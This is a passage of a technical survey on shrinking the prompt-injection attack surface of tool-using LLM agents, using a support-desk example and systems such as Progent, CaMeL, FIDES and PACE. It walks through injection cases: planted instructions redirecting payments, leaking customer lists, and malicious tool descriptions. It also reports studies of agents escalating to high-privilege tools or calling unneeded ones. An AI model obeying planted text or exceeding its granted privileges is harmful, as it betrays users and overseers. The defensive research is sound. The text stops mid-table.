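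**Third-party tool descriptions.** A tool's description tells the model what the tool does and how to call it. If an outside supplier writes the description, it is another untrusted source. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) moved the same malicious instruction from the data a tool returns to the tool's schema, the specification of how to call it. In 35 of 78 pairs of models, this reversed which model was safer. A model that resists malicious instructions in emails may therefore be vulnerable to them in tool descriptions.

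Suppose the company adds an outside courier's parcel tracker. The tracker's description and its results are two new sources, and the query sent to the courier is a new action. The assistant now has 6 sources and 6 actions, which make 36 pairs.

The supplier can also attack without manipulating the model. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes updates that add malicious code to a tool after a company has approved it. The tool could read private files during an ordinary request and still return a normal result. The pair count does not include this attack because no planted text has to influence the model. The tool's code and update process therefore need separate entries in the inventory.

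**Harm without an attacker.** *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or accidentally trigger. Lecture slides from UT Austin likewise list an out-of-date file among things that could misdirect an agent. The argument for including accidents is that an agent has the same privileges when it makes a mistake as when an attacker controls it.

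The pair count is a poor measure of this danger because a model can make a mistake without reading any untrusted text. Blocking web pages as a source would cut the support assistant's pairs from 20 to 15, but the assistant could still take the same five actions by mistake. A company worried about errors such as the faulty database command that Van hamme and colleagues describe should count only the actions.

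If the attack surface consists of sources, actions and the connections between them, a company can report a reduction only after it removes or separates some of these. Switching to a more resistant model would leave all 20 source-action pairs in place. If the definition also included susceptibility, the switch would count as a reduction, but a better attack could reverse it without any change to the system. A weakness of the narrower definition is that a company could lower its count by removing a source that attackers would rarely use.

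### Exposure, susceptibility and damage

Much of this dispute is easier to handle if a company measures exposure, susceptibility and damage separately. Exposure is what an attacker can reach, including the sources, the actions and the connections between them. Susceptibility is how often an attack succeeds once the model has read it. Damage is how much harm a successful attack does.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) examined internet-facing servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. Of the servers it tested, 91.8% had no OAuth, a common way to control who may use a service. It also found 687 tools that could run shell commands and had no access controls. These figures measure how much is open to attackers, not how often attacks succeed.

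Guo and colleagues measured susceptibility by counting only the attacks that the agent had read:

success rate at a location = Pr(attack succeeds | agent reads the planted text there)

The condition matters because agents do not read everything. In the coding tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the two documentation files in fewer than 5% of its runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files. Attacks in the documentation often succeeded when the agent read them, although there were too few cases for a precise estimate. A success rate over all runs would have made these files look safe only because the agent rarely opened them. A small change to the task, such as a request to read the documentation first, could make the agent open them far more often.

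*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) measures damage by blast radius for attacks that hijack an agent, by the size of the error for attacks that falsify an analysis, and by extra resource use for attacks that aim to waste resources. It separately reports how often attacks succeed.

The pair count does not measure how much damage an attack could do. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) divides a data theft attack into three stages: taking in the attacker's text, collecting private data and sending it out. The pair count covers the first and last stages but not the second. If the support assistant could look up only the customer whose complaint it was handling, it would still have 20 pairs, but a successful attack would expose one customer's records instead of everyone's.

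The table compares this change with three others.

| Change to the support assistant | Exposure | Susceptibility | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the shell | 20 to 16 pairs | Little change | Lower worst case |
| Stop reading web pages | 20 to 15 pairs | Depends on the remaining sources | Same worst case |
| Use a more resistant model | Same | Lower | Same worst case |
| Look up only the current customer's records | Same | Little change | Less data to steal |

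A change can also improve one measure and worsen another. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) warns that uninstalling security software can reduce the attack surface without making a system safer. The same could happen in an LLM-integrated system where an attack detector reads incoming email. The detector is itself an entry point for untrusted text, so removing it would reduce the attack surface, but more attacks would then reach the assistant.

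## Removing tools, permissions and data access

The most direct way to reduce the attack surface is to give the model less authority. Deleting a tool lowers exposure, and narrowing what a tool can reach limits the damage an attack can do. Both follow the principle of least privilege (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which holds that a component should have only the rights its job needs. But Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* observes that companies typically fix an agent's credentials when they set it up, so during every task the agent has access to every tool its role might ever need.

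### The confused deputy problem

Excess rights are dangerous because an agent can become a confused deputy, using its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition formally. Let R be the set of all pairs of a party and a resource that this party may access. An agent that accesses a target acts as a confused deputy when

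(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent's account can read that database because the agent also does administrative work, so the agent runs the query and shows the employee the result. The database allows the query because it checks only the permissions of the agent's account.

This condition misses many indirect injections. An employee who uses the support assistant may open any customer's record, so the pair (employee, customer records) is in R. If a stranger's email makes the assistant look up those records, the employee's rights permit the lookup even though the employee never asked for it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the term more broadly. An agent is a confused deputy whenever injected content makes it use its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal.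 Limiting the agent to the user's own rights prevents the salary leak but not the lookup triggered by the stranger's email.

Popular software for building agents leaves much of this problem to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three control which tools the model can see, but by default none checks whether the company permits a particular call with its particular values. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, a fixed model output contained a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call because the tool existed and the account number was well formed. Developers can add a check themselves, so the audit describes the defaults, not every system built on them.

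### Removing and narrowing tools

**Deleting unused tools and connectors.** Planted text can't trigger a tool that doesn't exist, so deletion is the most dependable measure. It works poorly when a remaining tool can do the same thing. If the company deletes the support assistant's mail sender but keeps the shell, the count falls from 20 source-action pairs to 16, but an attacker may still be able to send email with a shell command. So it makes sense to delete the most general tool first.

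Deleting a tool can also leave its permissions behind. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, comparing the permissions each one requested with the smallest set that would support its advertised functions. Six connectors requested more permissions than they needed.

| Connector | Operations its permissions allowed | Operations under the smallest sufficient set |
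|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors were advertised as read-only, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting emails and events. The vendors may have changed these settings since. Administrators should still check the permissions the service has granted as well as the list of tools.

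**Exposing only the tools a task needs.** When a company needs a tool only some of the time, software outside the model can hide it until a task calls for it. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and Giloni, 2026) filters the tools at every step. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while reading planted instructions, attack success fell substantially and task performance stayed high.

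Hiding tools can't block an attack that needs the same tool as the task. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) describes an AgentDojo task in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The agent has to change the amount of standing order 7 to 1,200, but instructions planted in the notice tell it to redirect standing order 6 to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule based only on tool names must allow both or block both. Sharma and colleagues calculated that even a perfect list of allowed tools for each task would leave 99 of 609 attacks possible.

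Developers have to limit more than which tools an agent can call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which developers can apply least privilege: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs a tool, what values the call contains, what data the tool returns and what rights the agent passes to other agents.

**Replacing a general tool with narrow functions.** A shell accepts any command and an unrestricted SQL tool accepts any query, so whoever controls the tool can do everything its account can do. A narrow function takes only a few values of fixed types, and ordinary code builds the command from them.

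Suppose the support assistant uses its shell mainly to search delivery logs. The company could replace the shell with a function that takes an order number and returns that order's log. Planted text could then make the assistant fetch the wrong order's log, but could not change which command runs. Calling the function is not a consequential action, because it changes nothing, runs no code of the attacker's choosing and sends nothing out. The assistant therefore has 16 pairs, the same number as if the company had deleted the shell, but employees can still use it to search the logs.

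A value can have the correct type and still be unsafe. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a type check can reject a malformed account number but not a well-formed one that belongs to an attacker. The function also needs a list of permitted accounts or an upper limit on the amount. Developers can also undo the benefit of fixed types by adding a free-text "filter" option that goes straight into the database query.

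### Narrowing data access

**Read-only roles.** A company can give the assistant a read-only database account, so that the database itself blocks writes. With the shell already removed, this lowers the support assistant's count from 16 pairs to 12. It does not prevent theft, because an attacker can steal the customer list just by reading it.

**Short-lived credentials tied to the user** can replace a shared service account. The system can obtain a token in the employee's name when a task starts, limit it to that task and let it expire soon afterwards. In the salary example, the database would receive the employee's identity and reject the query.

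A short token lifetime also limits token theft, in which an attacker copies a token and uses it elsewhere. Keeping the token away from the model makes theft harder. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the agent submits a call, and a separate program checks it and adds the user's credentials only if the call is permitted.

Permission expiry matters even when every call passes its authorization check. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from maintaining least privilege throughout a task, since an agent can keep a permission long after its last legitimate use. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools and data, recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed.

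These credentials don't protect the system when the employee's own rights are broad, as a support employee's usually are. An injected instruction can make the system use a valid token within seconds. The company can narrow the token further by tying it to the customer whose complaint is open.

When an assistant searches documents, it should retrieve only those the requesting user may open. The search index can store each passage with its document's access list, so that the retriever can discard forbidden passages before it selects any. Checking the model's answer afterwards is weaker, because the model has already read the text and may paraphrase it or pass it to a tool.

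A copied access list can be out of date. If an employee leaves a project, the index may keep returning the project's documents to them until the next update. Summaries and memory notes can also expose restricted content unless they inherit the restrictions of the documents they draw on. Access rights also don't show who wrote a document. A support employee may legitimately open a file that a malicious customer uploaded, so the document store remains an untrusted source and the pair count stays the same.

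### Pinning and reviewing MCP servers

Before using an outside supplier's MCP server, a company can review the server's code and tool descriptions, then record the exact version and a cryptographic fingerprint of its files. It can then refuse to load anything that differs. This practice, called pinning, blocks malicious code that the supplier adds after approval.

The review should compare a tool's behavior with its description. Betser and colleagues partly automate this by reconstructing a tool's interface from its code and from records of test runs. In further experiments, they found the method robust to attacks through tool descriptions.

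Pinning blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates, so someone has to review every new version. It is also much weaker for a server that runs on the supplier's machines, because the company can pin the descriptions it receives but can't see when the supplier changes the code behind them. For example, Mellafe Zuvic could inspect Stripe's public toolkit, but not any checks that Stripe's remote MCP service might add. Even a legitimate server that the company has approved can return untrustworthy results, such as a parcel tracker returning a delivery note that an attacker wrote.

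### How much authority agents use when they have a choice

A company might keep broad tools available and rely on the model to choose narrow ones. Researchers have tested how models make this choice when no attacker is involved.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three standard tools and three high-privilege tools, and any one of the six can complete it. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call succeeds. The over-privileged use rate is the share of tasks in which the agent uses a high-privilege tool within five turns, before trying all three standard tools.

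| Model | Over-privileged use rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% |

The rates for MiniMax, Grok, Gemini and GLM are calculations from the study's results for each type of risk.

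Escalation became more common as failures accumulated. GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In another case, a small Qwen model was asked to enrol a student in a biology course. When the normal enrolment tool returned a temporary "gateway unreachable" error with a request to retry, the model immediately switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

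General safety training did not fix over-privileged use. Yang and colleagues applied a published method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. For one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the harmfulness score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0% of tasks.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) ran all 544 tasks on eight models under five conditions. It added a label to each tool's description with the tool's privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. Over-privileged selection fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, with the largest drop in Qwen3.5-397B.

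| Condition | High-privilege tool before trying all standard ones | High-privilege tool at any point | Completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Irrelevant label (response time) | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege label | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Label and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

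The label by itself mostly delayed escalation. The model tried each of the three standard tools once, got a temporary error each time and then used a high-privilege tool, although retrying any standard tool would have worked. The instruction reduced escalation more because it told the model to retry at the same privilege level. Even with both the label and the instruction, the model used a high-privilege tool in 39.3% of tasks.

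Caution can also leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated early in only 1.5% of tasks without any label, but it completed just 19.9% of them. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failures. For a support desk, that is probably the better way to fail, since an employee can retry the task.

The benchmark is harsh because it builds at least one failure into every standard tool. When nothing failed, two of the smaller Qwen models used high-privilege tools in only 6% to 8% of tasks. Companies can therefore expect models to turn to these tools mainly during outages, when staff are also least likely to be watching individual tool calls.

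### The scope inflation ratio

An agent can also exceed its task by using too many ordinary tools. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, measure this with a scope inflation ratio:

scope inflation ratio = number of tools used ÷ number of tools needed

For example, when a bank customer asks for their current account balance, the agent needs one tool. If it uses two more to retrieve the transaction history and card details, the ratio of tools used to tools needed is 3 ÷ 1 = 3. A ratio of 1 does not prove that the agent chose correctly, since it could have used an unnecessary tool in place of a necessary one. The researchers therefore also report the share of necessary tools that the agent used.

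The tests covered seven models and 720 requests in eight areas that involve private data, including banking, healthcare and personnel systems. Average ratios ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3's low ratio is partly misleading because the model also skipped more necessary tools than any other. Vague wording had the largest effect, raising ratios from close to 1 for precise requests to about 2.7 for vague versions of the same requests.

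A tool counted as necessary only if the user's literal words required it. This standard is strict, but people who reviewed a sample of the extra calls judged 71% of them unwanted and 12% wanted.

The ratio also rose as the researchers offered more tools, but levelled off at about 2 once there were 24. Cutting a list of 48 tools to 24 would therefore change little, and a company would need a much shorter list to benefit. When the prompt listed exactly the permitted tools, the ratio fell to 0.96 and agents still used 95% of the necessary ones. When the list included extra tools, the agents made extra calls roughly in proportion. Every unnecessary lookup also brings more private data into the context, where a later injection could direct the model to send it out.

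### Enforcing task permissions outside the model

Several systems check each call in separate software and refuse those that the task does not need, whereas labels and instructions only influence the model's choice.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules about tool names and the values in a call. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. It works as follows:

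1. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. They permit only a search for Alice's email with that subject.
2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack.
3. A solver, which is a program that compares logical conditions, finds that these rules permit more than before. They take effect only after approval.
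4. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name. This permits less than before, so it takes effect automatically.
5. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so the software blocks the call.

The language model that writes the rules can be fooled, but it cannot expand the agent's permissions without approval. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

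A low attack success rate can still hide unnecessary permissions, because a test only shows what the agent tried to do. Sharma and colleagues therefore present each defence with calls that the agent never made. They give each unnecessary call a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether its effects are reversible and how far they reach, and calculate

leakage = total weight of unnecessary calls allowed ÷ total weight of unnecessary calls offered

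Suppose a defence faces two unnecessary calls, a balance check with a weight of 1 and a payment to a stranger with a weight of 27. Allowing only the balance check gives a leakage of 1 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.04, while allowing only the payment gives 27 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.96.

Sharma and colleagues tested five defences on AgentDojo: Progent, AC4A, CaMeL, Permission Assistant and the Auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In AC4A, a model writes access rules once per task. CaMeL tracks where each value came from. In Permission Assistant and Auto mode, a model judges each call. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or made the decisions in all the results below.

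| Defence | Leakage | Attacks left possible | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 0.103 | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code Auto mode | 0.301 | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |

An attack counts as possible if the defence would allow every call it needs, whether or not the agent would make those calls. Progent and AC4A have almost the same leakage, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. Tight permissions therefore need not make agents much less useful, though a poor set of rules can. Progent's rules were still too loose in places. In the rent task, they allowed a payment of 0.01 as well as the correct payment of 1,200.

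The leakage figures depend on judgments about harm and necessity. AgentDojo's checks confirm 27% of the labels, and the rest follow from how the researchers constructed the calls. The weights also treat a simple read as the least harmful call, which suits a bank transfer task better than a support desk that handles customer data.

Another approach removes the language model from rule writing. In ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic built, the company's staff write the rules. The software allows a call only if the tool is on the approved list, the values are permitted, the amount is within its limit and a repeated request cannot run twice. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that adapted to its refusals, and it permitted all 10 legitimate calls. The enforcing code needs security testing too, because an early version accepted a payment amount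 of "not a number", a special value that the comparison with the limit did not reject.

### The cost of tighter permissions

Developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) often had to limit the qualities that made their products agents, such as autonomy and tool use, to reduce risk. If the support assistant has a read-only account, for example, employees have to make every correction themselves.

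Approvals also take employees' time. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to a Gmail agent that had to ask before using a new group of permissions. Between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. The permission checks added only 1% to 6% to the running time, so the demand on users' attention is the larger burden. Users who face too many prompts may start approving them without reading. Broader permission groups reduce the number of prompts but let the agent use every operation in the group, including those an attacker wants.

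Writing permission rules by hand requires security expertise, and someone must update them whenever a tool or a job changes. Asking a language model to choose the permissions saves that work but gives uneven results. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, commercial models chose the smallest sufficient set 70% to 83% of the time, while open models did so 20% to 34% of the time.

Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* describes cases in which two permissions are each sufficient and minimal, but neither includes the other. For example, to explain a late delivery, the support assistant could have access to the shipping status of all orders or to one customer's complete file. Least privilege does not determine which is better, so the company has to decide which data would be worse to leak.

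## Keeping untrusted text from deciding actions

In the rent task that Sharma and colleagues describe, the agent must be able to read the landlord's notice and change a standing order. A designer can keep both abilities but prevent the text of the notice from determining which standing order changes. For the support assistant, this approach reduces the number of source-action pairs without removing access to any source or tool.

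### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving one system access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If a system has all three, an attacker can plant text that directs the model to read the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

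A single connector can supply all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub. The server could access private code, publish proposed changes and read public bug reports, which anyone can file. Users can also assemble the trifecta by combining tools from several suppliers, even if no supplier has made a mistake.

The support assistant has all three parts of the trifecta. The company can't remove the untrusted content, because complaints arrive by email, or the private data, because employees need customers' records. It can remove only the outgoing channels: the mail sender, the URL fetcher, outside images and the shell. Closing all of them would leave at most four source-action pairs, each ending in a database write. An attacker could still use those writes to redirect a parcel or approve a refund, because the trifecta covers only data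 theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, covers such changes too. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not work without oversight from a person or another reliable check. The table applies the rule to the support assistant.

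| Properties kept | What the company would change | Effect on complaint handling |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | The assistant drafts replies and corrections, and an employee approves them | Possible, but takes employees' time |
| A and C | The assistant works only with invented records | Useless for real complaints |
| B and C | The assistant reads only text that staff wrote | It can't read the complaint |

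Meta also permits a one-way switch during a session. For example, the assistant could search the web first, then lose its outgoing channels before it opens any customer's record.

Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can together do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, not only private data, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

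The reply answers the objection but makes the rule depend on what a company considers sensitive. Suppose a company adds a tool that issues gift cards. If the company reads B as only "private data", it could let an agent with no access to customer records read strangers' emails and issue gift cards. Under Ayzenberg's reading, the gift card system is sensitive, so the same agent has all three properties.

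An agent that reads untrusted input and has access to private data can also cause harm, even if it can't act. A planted sentence could make the agent tell an employee that a customer qualifies for a refund, and the employee might pay it. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer or an agent's own mistakes.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Many useful agents need all three properties, and a person can't check every step. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose six designs for such agents. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. The researchers doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent safe with current models, so each design leaves the agent unable to do some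 tasks.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls from the user's request alone, and software then runs the list. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and email the result to the manager's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email.

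Suppose an employee asks the support assistant to tell a customer where an order is. The plan is to read the customer's email, look up the order and send one reply. Two untrusted sources, the email and the delivery note in the order record, can influence one action, which makes 2 pairs instead of 20. Counting across every plan the assistant might write would still give 20, since another request could require the shell. A company that uses this pattern should therefore report both the total and the largest number of pairs in any one plan.

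A plan with few tools can still be dangerous if planted text controls the values passed to those tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant whose plan contains only commands to find and move files. A planted instruction could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

### A quarantined model that reads but cannot act

The system still has to read the untrusted text, and Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, suggested using a second model for this. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as $VAR. The privileged model can use that name in a tool call without seeing the contents, and the software then inserts the stored value.

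This design keeps planted instructions away from the model that chooses actions, but doesn't protect the values used in those actions. Willison credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model passes that address on without seeing it, so the tool call the user wanted sends the document to the attacker.

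Three of the other patterns handle narrower jobs.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never sees their results | Choose another permitted action, if the attacker controls the request |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for the attacker's own document |
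| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the context once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

Map-reduce would suit an employee's request for every uploaded invoice from this month. A malicious file could be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it couldn't make the assistant open other files. Context-minimisation suits a chatbot that talks to customers directly. If a customer asks for the price of a car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount, the model that writes the answer doesn't receive the instruction.

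In the remaining pattern, code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program that calls tools and quarantined models. CaMeL is the best-known example.

### One customer email through CaMeL

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL combines the two models with a record of where each value came from and who may read it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describe how the parts fit together.

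Suppose a customer named Dana emails the support desk about order 5512 and hides two instructions for the assistant in the message. The first is to report on order 7730, which belongs to somebody else, and the second is to send the customer list to an outside mailbox. An employee types, "Find the order number in the latest email from dana@example.com and send that address the delivery status."

1. The privileged model sees the employee's request, but not the email, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python:

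```
mail = get_latest_email(sender="dana@example.com")
order = ask_quarantined_model("Find the order number", mail, output=int)
status = get_delivery_status(order)
send_email(recipient="dana@example.com", body=status)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. No line sends the customer list anywhere, so that instruction has no effect.
3. The interpreter tags the email's text with its source.
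4. The quarantined model reads the email. It has to return a number, so it can't pass on a sentence of instructions, but the hidden text can make it return 7730. The interpreter tags this number as derived from the email.
5. The delivery status of order 7730 arrives with a tag that lists its permitted readers, namely the support staff and the customer who placed the order.
6. Before the mail tool runs, a policy checks the call. The policy is a Python function, and it receives the tool's name, the values and their tags. The recipient is trusted because the employee typed it, but Dana is not a permitted reader of the status, so the policy refuses.

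The last step works only if the company's database tool supplies the reader tags and the policy checks them. Otherwise, Dana receives a stranger's delivery details. If the program had taken the recipient's address from the email, a policy on trusted recipients could have blocked the message or asked the employee to confirm it.

The quarantined model's task is easier than the planner's, so a company could use a small model that runs on its own machines. The supplier of the larger model would then never receive the customer's email.

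### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES. Its planner chooses one step at a time and can read trusted results along the way, so it does not require a complete program in advance. Every value has a confidentiality label, which specifies who may read it, and an integrity label, which indicates whether an attacker could have influenced it.

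When the agent combines two values, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. For confidentiality, this means that only people who could read both values may read the result. If a reply draws on Dana's order and on another customer's, its permitted readers are

{staff, Dana} ∩ {staff, other customer} = {staff}

The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who will receive it is a permitted reader. Dana is not a permitted reader, so the software blocks the reply. A separate policy allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. A company can apply that policy to part of a call, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message body.

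The mail tool labels the body of Dana's email as untrusted. Because the planner's context is still trusted, FIDES stores the body in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner uses a quarantined model to extract the order number, receives the result as another variable and passes it to the lookup tool. It can still send the reply because its own context contains no untrusted text. If it read the email directly, its whole context would become untrusted, and the software would refuse any later call that requires a trusted context.

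Sometimes the planner needs information from the email to choose the next step. FIDES lets it query the quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as yes or no to whether the customer wants a refund. A yes or no carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so the company may decide to let the planner see it. An attacker can still profit from that bit if a "yes" starts a refund.

### PACE

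In *PACE* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues present a system that lets the agent read everything and checks each tool call immediately before it runs. They designed it partly for malicious tool descriptions, which an agent reads while planning, and argue that a company can't always catch these by reviewing a tool beforehand. For example, two versions of a mail tool may have the same code but different descriptions of how to write the message. One description prescribes a fixed template, and the other tells the model to copy a password from its context. A review of the code alone would approve or reject both versions together.

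In the example, an agent protected by PACE might obey Dana and propose an email containing the customer list. PACE would then do two things:

1. It traces the values in the call back to their sources. If untrusted or secret data could reach an unsafe effect, it looks for the cheapest way to break the connection, which often means blocking the call.
2. It lists the call's concrete effects and compares them with permissions derived only from the employee's request. The employee asked for a message to Dana, so a message to another mailbox fails this check.

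Order 7730 is harder to protect because the employee didn't name an order number. PACE could refuse the lookup only if the permissions limited lookups to Dana's own orders.

Li and colleagues prove that a strict version of PACE prevents the untrusted and secret sources it has recorded from reaching unsafe effects. They tested a more permissive version. When the tracing step blocks a call whose effects match the request, this version can restore the call, but the proof doesn't cover restored calls. The tracing also misses secrets that the model has paraphrased or translated.

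### The AgentDojo benchmark

Researchers have tested all three systems on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates email, chat, travel and bank accounts. It pairs every ordinary task with every attacker's goal in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (chat and web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
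| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account. Fixed code checks whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model to judge the result, because a planted instruction could fool that model too.

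The benchmark measures the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed correctly during one, and the attack success rate. The best models of 2024 completed less than 66% of tasks, and less than 25% of attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a larger version with more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks.

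### Attack success and task completion

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o in 2025. The completion rates below are averages of their results for the four environments, without attacks.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50.0% |

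The policy checks stopped the attacks, and hiding untrusted data in variables recovered some of the lost tasks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gap between FIDES and the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. The planner has to use variables correctly, so better models may lose fewer tasks.

The counts of zero successful attacks depend on how Costa and colleagues scored the attacks and labelled the data. AgentDojo's own scoring counted 3 successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues discounted cases in which the software had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had only altered some text. They also labelled a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result therefore shows that the policies work when the labels are right, but a company has to label its data without knowing which attacks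 will come.

The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, says the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Li and colleagues got worse results when they reran CaMeL in 2026 to compare it with PACE. Each attack rate in this table is for the group of attacks that worked best against that system and model.

| Model | Measure | Undefended | CaMeL | PACE |
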